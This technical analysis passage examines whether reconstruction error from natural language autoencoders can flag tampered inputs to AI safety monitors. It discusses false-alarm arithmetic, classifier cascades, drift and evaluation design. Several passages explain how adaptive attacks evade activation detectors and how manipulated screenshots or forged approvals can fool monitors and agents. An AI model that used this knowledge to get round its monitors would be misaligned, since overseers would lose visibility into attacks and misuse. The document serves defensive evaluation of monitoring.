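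Bazzani and Mossing found that long training can make an NLA less useful for some tasks. The NLA first got better and then got worse at revealing which method a model used for a mathematics problem, or which period a book came from, while the reconstruction reward kept rising. They suggest that the verbalizer drops information that contributes little to the reconstruction. They reduced false statements by adding a separate reward for factual accuracy. This reward worked only when they applied it briefly at the end of training, because longer use made the descriptions vague.

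### The reconstruction score as an alarm

No published study appears to have used an NLA's reconstruction score to detect tampering. Researchers use the score to train and compare NLAs, and they look for problems by reading the descriptions.

The score would have several weaknesses as an alarm. The error on clean inputs is already large and could hide a small change. The verbalizer also samples its words at random, so the same activation can get a different description and a different error each time. A defender could average several descriptions, but each one takes hundreds of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, and an agent's record can be far longer. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the computation by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens before describing them. This helped reveal fabrications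 that spanned a long passage, but diluted information present at only a few tokens.

Unusual but harmless activations could cause false alarms. In early experiments on Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw rare, very large errors from activations much longer than the rest. They now scale every activation to the same length, which removes this source of error but also hides any attack that changes only the length.

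The score may also be too insensitive. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to lightly retrained versions of the models they were built for, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. Some of the retrained models concealed a secret word, and in most cases it could be recovered by comparing their activations with those of the original models. The descriptions could therefore reveal a change in the model that hardly affected the score. Retraining a model is different from tampering with its input, but an attack on the input could likewise change what the activation represents while hardly affecting the score.

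### Activation detectors under attack

In 2024, Bailey and colleagues showed that optimised inputs can keep activation-based anomaly detectors quiet.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested detectors of altered images on image classifiers. The detectors measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of normal images. One caught 100% of altered images when the attacker ignored it and 0% when the attacker took it into account. Another flagged every altered image even under the adaptive attack, but its threshold was set on the same images it had been fitted to, and it also flagged 77% of new, clean images. A detector that flags almost everything will catch most attacks, so a claim of robustness means little without a false positive rate measured on new data.

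Defenders have responded by reading activations from more of the model. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) breaks an earlier activation-based jailbreak detector and proposes a replacement. The new detector compares a prompt's activations across several layers and token positions with the patterns of ordinary harmless and harmful requests, and flags a prompt that fits neither. Its threshold is set for a false positive rate of 5%, and it needs no jailbreaks for calibration. An attack is harder than against a single-layer detector because the attacker has to control more measurements at once. It is not necessarily impossible, since Carlini and Wagner found images that got past 32 autoencoders at once.

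### Whether it helps to look inside

The main argument for reading activations is that an attacker can disguise a harmful request but cannot remove it. To write a plan for a robbery, a model has to represent the robbery somewhere. Results from Liang and colleagues' probes support this. On average, the probes rated jailbreaks as less unsafe than plainly harmful requests but more unsafe than harmless inputs.

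However, reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar an activation is, and the harmful content that the argument is about may be familiar. An NLA trained on a broad collection of text can probably restore an activation that represents a robbery, because that text includes many robberies. The error is more likely to rise if the autoencoder was trained only on harmless activations, or if probes first pick out the harmful content. In the second case, the probes already provide much of the evidence.

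The argument also applies only to a model that is itself producing the harm. A fooled monitor need not represent any harm. If a tampered screenshot makes a monitor represent a payment form as a weather forecast, its later activations may look like those of a monitor reading a real forecast. An agent that pays an invoice because of a forged approval represents the payment as approved, as it would if the approval were genuine. Its activations can be entirely normal, in which case an autoencoder would restore them well.

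Denamganaï gives a more general limit. Because a model computes its activations from the text and its own parameters, the activations cannot contain more information than the text about any fact that the text alone settles. But they can make that information easier to extract. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the activations can be less necessary when a stronger model reads the text.

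Activations can contain information about a model's processing that the text does not reveal. For example, Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint and tested whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could tell from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Evidence that activations help with such causal questions is mixed. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

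A monitor can miss a harm even if the model represents it, because an NLA normally reads only one layer at one token. Bazzani and Mossing worked with models trained to keep a word secret, and for six of the words their standard NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. In the audit of the model with a hidden motive, an NLA trained just before the middle of the network described the motive. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the resulting habits but never the motive.

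## What the check would add to a working monitor

Many of the detection results above come from tests in which about half the inputs were attacks. In daily use, almost all of a monitor's inputs are harmless, and the monitor already catches some of the attacks. So the value of a reconstruction check depends on how many harmless inputs it flags and whether it catches attacks the monitor misses.

### A hundred attacks in a million inputs

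Suppose an attacker has manipulated 100 of the million inputs that a monitor reads. A check that catches 95% of the manipulated inputs and flags 5% of the clean ones raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 530 is real. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same check would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about 1 alarm in 12 would be real.

Both results follow from one rule:

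*odds that an alarm is real = odds before the alarm × catch rate / false positive rate*.

The odds before the alarm are 1 to 9,999. An alarm from the first check raises them 19-fold (95/5), and an alarm from the second raises them 950-fold. Improving the catch rate from 95% to 100% would raise the odds after an alarm by only about a twentieth.

An adaptive attacker can lower the catch rate much further. When attackers also aimed for a good reconstruction, the capsule network's check caught 34% of the successful attacks on MNIST and 3% on SVHN, at a 5% false positive rate. The table applies these catch rates to the million inputs.

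| Share of attacks caught | Real alarms at 5% false positives | Real alarms at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 530 | 1 in 12 |
| 34% | 1 in 1,470 | 1 in 30 |
| 3% | 1 in 16,700 | 1 in 330 |

With a catch rate of 3% and a false positive rate of 5%, the chance that a flagged input was tampered with is lower than the original 1 in 10,000. The right-hand column also overstates the check's performance, because a stricter threshold normally misses more attacks. Liang and colleagues' detector caught nearly all attacks on LLaVA when it flagged 10% of harmless inputs, but only 49% when it flagged 1%. Among the million inputs, the stricter setting would cut false alarms from about 100,000 to 10,000 but miss 51 of the 100 attacks.

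False alarms are a bigger problem when an agent's tasks are long. If a check reads 100 clean screenshots during a task and has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, assuming the errors are independent. If the chance per screenshot is 0.1%, this falls to 9.5%. In practice, false alarms would cluster on unusual pages, so some tasks would set off many and others none.

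### False alarms in deployed classifiers

Anthropic has published figures from real traffic for its constitutional classifiers, which check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic, which the paper calls impractically high. A revised version added 0.38 percentage points to the chatbot's refusal rate and 23.7% to its computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports reducing refusals to 0.05% of queries, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation.

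| System | Inputs | Share flagged | Alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifiers, 2025 prototype | Claude.ai traffic | 44% | 440,000 |
| Constitutional classifiers, 2025 revision | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% (increase) | 3,800 |
| Constitutional classifiers, 2026 | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% | 500 |
| Capsule network's check | Clean test images | 5% | 50,000 |
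| Liang and colleagues' autoencoder | Harmless test inputs | 10% | 100,000 |
| MirrorCheck on BLIP-2 | Clean photographs | 11.1% | 111,000 |

The 0.05% counts every refused query, including any real attempts at misuse, so the false positive rate is at most 0.05%. The improvement since 2025 is harder to judge. The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic found that it was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic.

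By either measure, a reconstruction check that flags 5% of clean inputs would raise far more alarms than the monitor it protects. Adding it to the 2026 system and refusing everything it flagged would multiply refusals by about 100.

Operators accept higher false-alarm rates when the harm they fear is serious enough and the response is mild. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that cover cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. When a classifier triggers, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic reported that classifiers triggered, correctly or not, in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, even those that were very likely harmless, because misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August cut biology-related triggers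 by about 85%.

Anthropic still lost some goodwill over this caution. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that users of one founder's company wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. And 5% of sessions is a much lighter burden than 5% of inputs, since a session can contain hundreds of inputs.

### When the misses overlap

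A second check adds protection only if it catches attacks that the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, and the check, tested by itself, misses 200. If *m* and *c* are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, the share of attacks that pass both is

*mc + ρ√(m(1 − m)c(1 − c))*.

| Relation between the misses | Attacks that pass both |
|---|---|
| The check catches everything the monitor misses | 0 |
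| Independent (*ρ* = 0) | 20 |
| Mildly correlated (*ρ* = 0.3) | 56 |
| The check misses everything the monitor misses | 100 |

In the last row, the check still catches 80% of all attacks, but the monitor had already caught all of those. Even the mild correlation between their errors removes nearly half the benefit that independent errors would bring.

A defender needs to know the check's miss rate on attacks that have already fooled the monitor, which depends on the attacker. For the capsule network on MNIST, the miss rate rose from about 0% under an ordinary attack to 66% under the Reconstructive Attack. An attacker who optimises against both systems is in effect searching for inputs that make both fail.

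Cunningham and colleagues measured this kind of overlap between an activation probe and separate language-model classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards. The probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers. They chose the averaging weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier together.

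They also set every combination to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so no combination could win simply by raising more alarms. Reconstruction checks need the same comparison, because a monitor allowed to flag an extra 5% of inputs can catch more attacks just by lowering its threshold. The check is worth adding only if it catches more attacks than the lower threshold would at the same false alarm rate.

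The check might catch faint perturbations that the monitor misses, because it tests for signs of tampering while the monitor tests for danger. Both would probably miss a false claim in plain language. If half of the monitor's misses are perturbations and half are plausible lies, a check that catches 80% of the perturbations and none of the lies would remove 40% of the misses.

A second check can be useful even if it is the weaker of the two. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses the safety of a conversation right after each of its own responses. On Claude Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags. Self-assessment has still revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. No reconstruction check has comparable evidence from real traffic.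 However, whatever misled the model during the conversation may also mislead its self-assessment.

### Screening first, judging later

A high false positive rate matters less if an alarm only triggers a closer look. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system refuses an exchange only if the combined score is too high. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces the idea to 2001 work on object detection, in which a first layer that needed little compute rejected most of the image regions that contained nothing of interest.

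A reconstruction check with 5% false positives would fit this role. Among the million inputs, it would send about 50,000 clean ones and 95 attacks to a stronger reviewer. If the reviewer flagged 1% of those clean inputs and 90% of the attacks, it would raise about 500 false alarms and 86 true ones, so about 1 alarm in 7 would be real. This works only if the manipulation does not also fool the reviewer. For example, perturbing the screenshot's pixels would not fool a reviewer that read the page's underlying text.

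The check would have to screen all inputs, or at least all those that the monitor passes. Running it only on flagged inputs would save computation but miss the attacks that fool the monitor. If the check's alarms were independent of the probe's, the larger classifier would receive about 10% of traffic instead of 5.5%. That classifier accounts for nearly all of the system's computation, so the overhead would rise from about 1% to nearly 2%, plus the computation for the check itself.

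The delay depends very much on the type of check. A small autoencoder takes very little time, but MirrorCheck takes 1.2 to 15 seconds per image, which would add 2 to 25 minutes to a task with 100 screenshots. A defender could let the agent continue with steps it can undo, and make it wait for the result only before a payment or a deletion. The software would then have to enforce the wait. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

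### When normal traffic changes

The autoencoder and its threshold reflect past traffic. Harmless inputs can therefore have higher reconstruction error when websites are redesigned, users arrive from new countries, or an update to the monitored model changes its activations.

When the average error of clean inputs rises, the false alarm rate grows by the largest factor at the strictest thresholds. If the errors follow a bell curve, a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average flags 0.1% of clean inputs. If the average then rises by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 1.8%, or 18 times as many. A threshold set to flag 5% would flag 26%, about five times as many.

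Even without drift, a rate measured on one collection may not hold on another. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in the first week on production traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The lower rates favoured the operator, but they could as easily have been higher. One week is also too short to show drift.

The operator's decisions also change the rate. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after temporarily withdrawing it, a new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cybersecurity tasks.

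The overall false alarm rate can be low even when the rate for a particular group is high. Suppose 1% of pages are in Thai and the check wrongly flags half of them, along with 0.05% of all other pages. The overall rate is 0.55%, but about nine in ten false alarms fall on Thai pages. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder version, in which refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes testers who could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its classifiers diverted or blocked some of their prompts. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

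Retraining the autoencoder on recent traffic would bring its reconstruction errors on new but harmless inputs back down. However, that traffic would include any unnoticed attacks, and the autoencoder could learn to reconstruct those too, so people would need to review some of the recent inputs. Anthropic keeps traffic from Fable-class models for 30 days, partly to find false positives and attacks spread over many requests.

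### What to do with an alarm

Blocking is the safest response to a real attack, but it is also the most disruptive when the alarm is false. It also shows attackers that an attempt failed, so they can change the input and try again. Logging the alarm for later review doesn't reveal this, but it lets the attack go ahead.

At two minutes each, 50,000 alarms take about 1,670 hours to review and 1,000 take about 33, so reviewers need to know where to start. Claude's self-assessment includes the kind of harm, a priority score and a one-sentence explanation. A reconstruction error is a single number, and a large one may only reflect an odd page layout. MirrorCheck's output is more informative, because a reviewer who sees a picture of a horseman next to a photograph of a leopard can tell at once what went wrong.

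Handing the task to another model is a middle course. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most applications, Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity queries and Opus 5 answers flagged biology queries. Professionals whose work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards. This approach suits dangerous requests because a less capable model gives less dangerous help, but a manipulated screenshot might fool a weaker agent even more easily. For a flagged screenshot, the system could instead give the page's text to a second monitor or ask the user to confirm the action. Confirming a bank transfer takes a few seconds, so a user might tolerate one unnecessary question in 20 transfers, but hardly one in every 20 screenshots.

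### A test that would settle the matter

A convincing test would first measure the whole system's false positive rate on inputs more recent than those used to set the thresholds. When Sharma and colleagues tuned their input and output classifiers together, they also began with the whole system's false positives, capping them on public sets of prompts before looking for the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks.

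Measuring a low rate accurately takes a large sample. A check with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% raises about 100 false alarms in 100,000 clean inputs, which is enough to measure the rate to within about a fifth. In 5,000 inputs it raises about five, and chance could easily double or halve that number. If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate of attacks is probably below 1%. MirrorCheck's test used ten images, which is far too few to support such a conclusion.

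The attacker should know both the monitor and the check and optimise against them together. If the defence relies on secrecy, the attacker should build a copy of it, as Carlini and Wagner recommend. The main result would be the share of attacks that go undetected, compared with the share for the monitor alone at the same false-alarm rate. An attack should count only if it still causes the intended harm. Sharma and colleagues, for example, measured how much dangerous detail remained in the answers attackers obtained by comparing them with answers from a model without safeguards.

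A failed attack proves little unless the testers can show that the search worked. They can run it against the monitor alone and against the check alone, where it should nearly always succeed, and give it more steps and random starts until the results stop improving. They can also enlarge the perturbation budget. With no limit, the attacker could replace the whole input with a harmless one that passes both systems, so a search that still fails is broken. An attacker who knows more should also never do worse than one who knows less. If the better-informed attacker does worse, as in Fetaya and colleagues' test on MNIST, the search is too weak.

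Tests should include attacks by people as well as automated ones. Cunningham and colleagues offered testers up to $35,000, and in more than 1,700 hours they found one serious way past the 2026 system. Reporting the effort alongside the result lets readers compare tests of different sizes. Testers should have access to the complete system, because evaluating the classifiers alone would not have revealed the programming error in Sharma and colleagues' tests.

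The clean inputs should be chosen as carefully as the attacks. For a monitor that reads screenshots, they should include pages in rare languages, dense tables, broken layouts and sites that went online after the training data ended, with a separate false positive rate for each group. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did, even though all had the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations.
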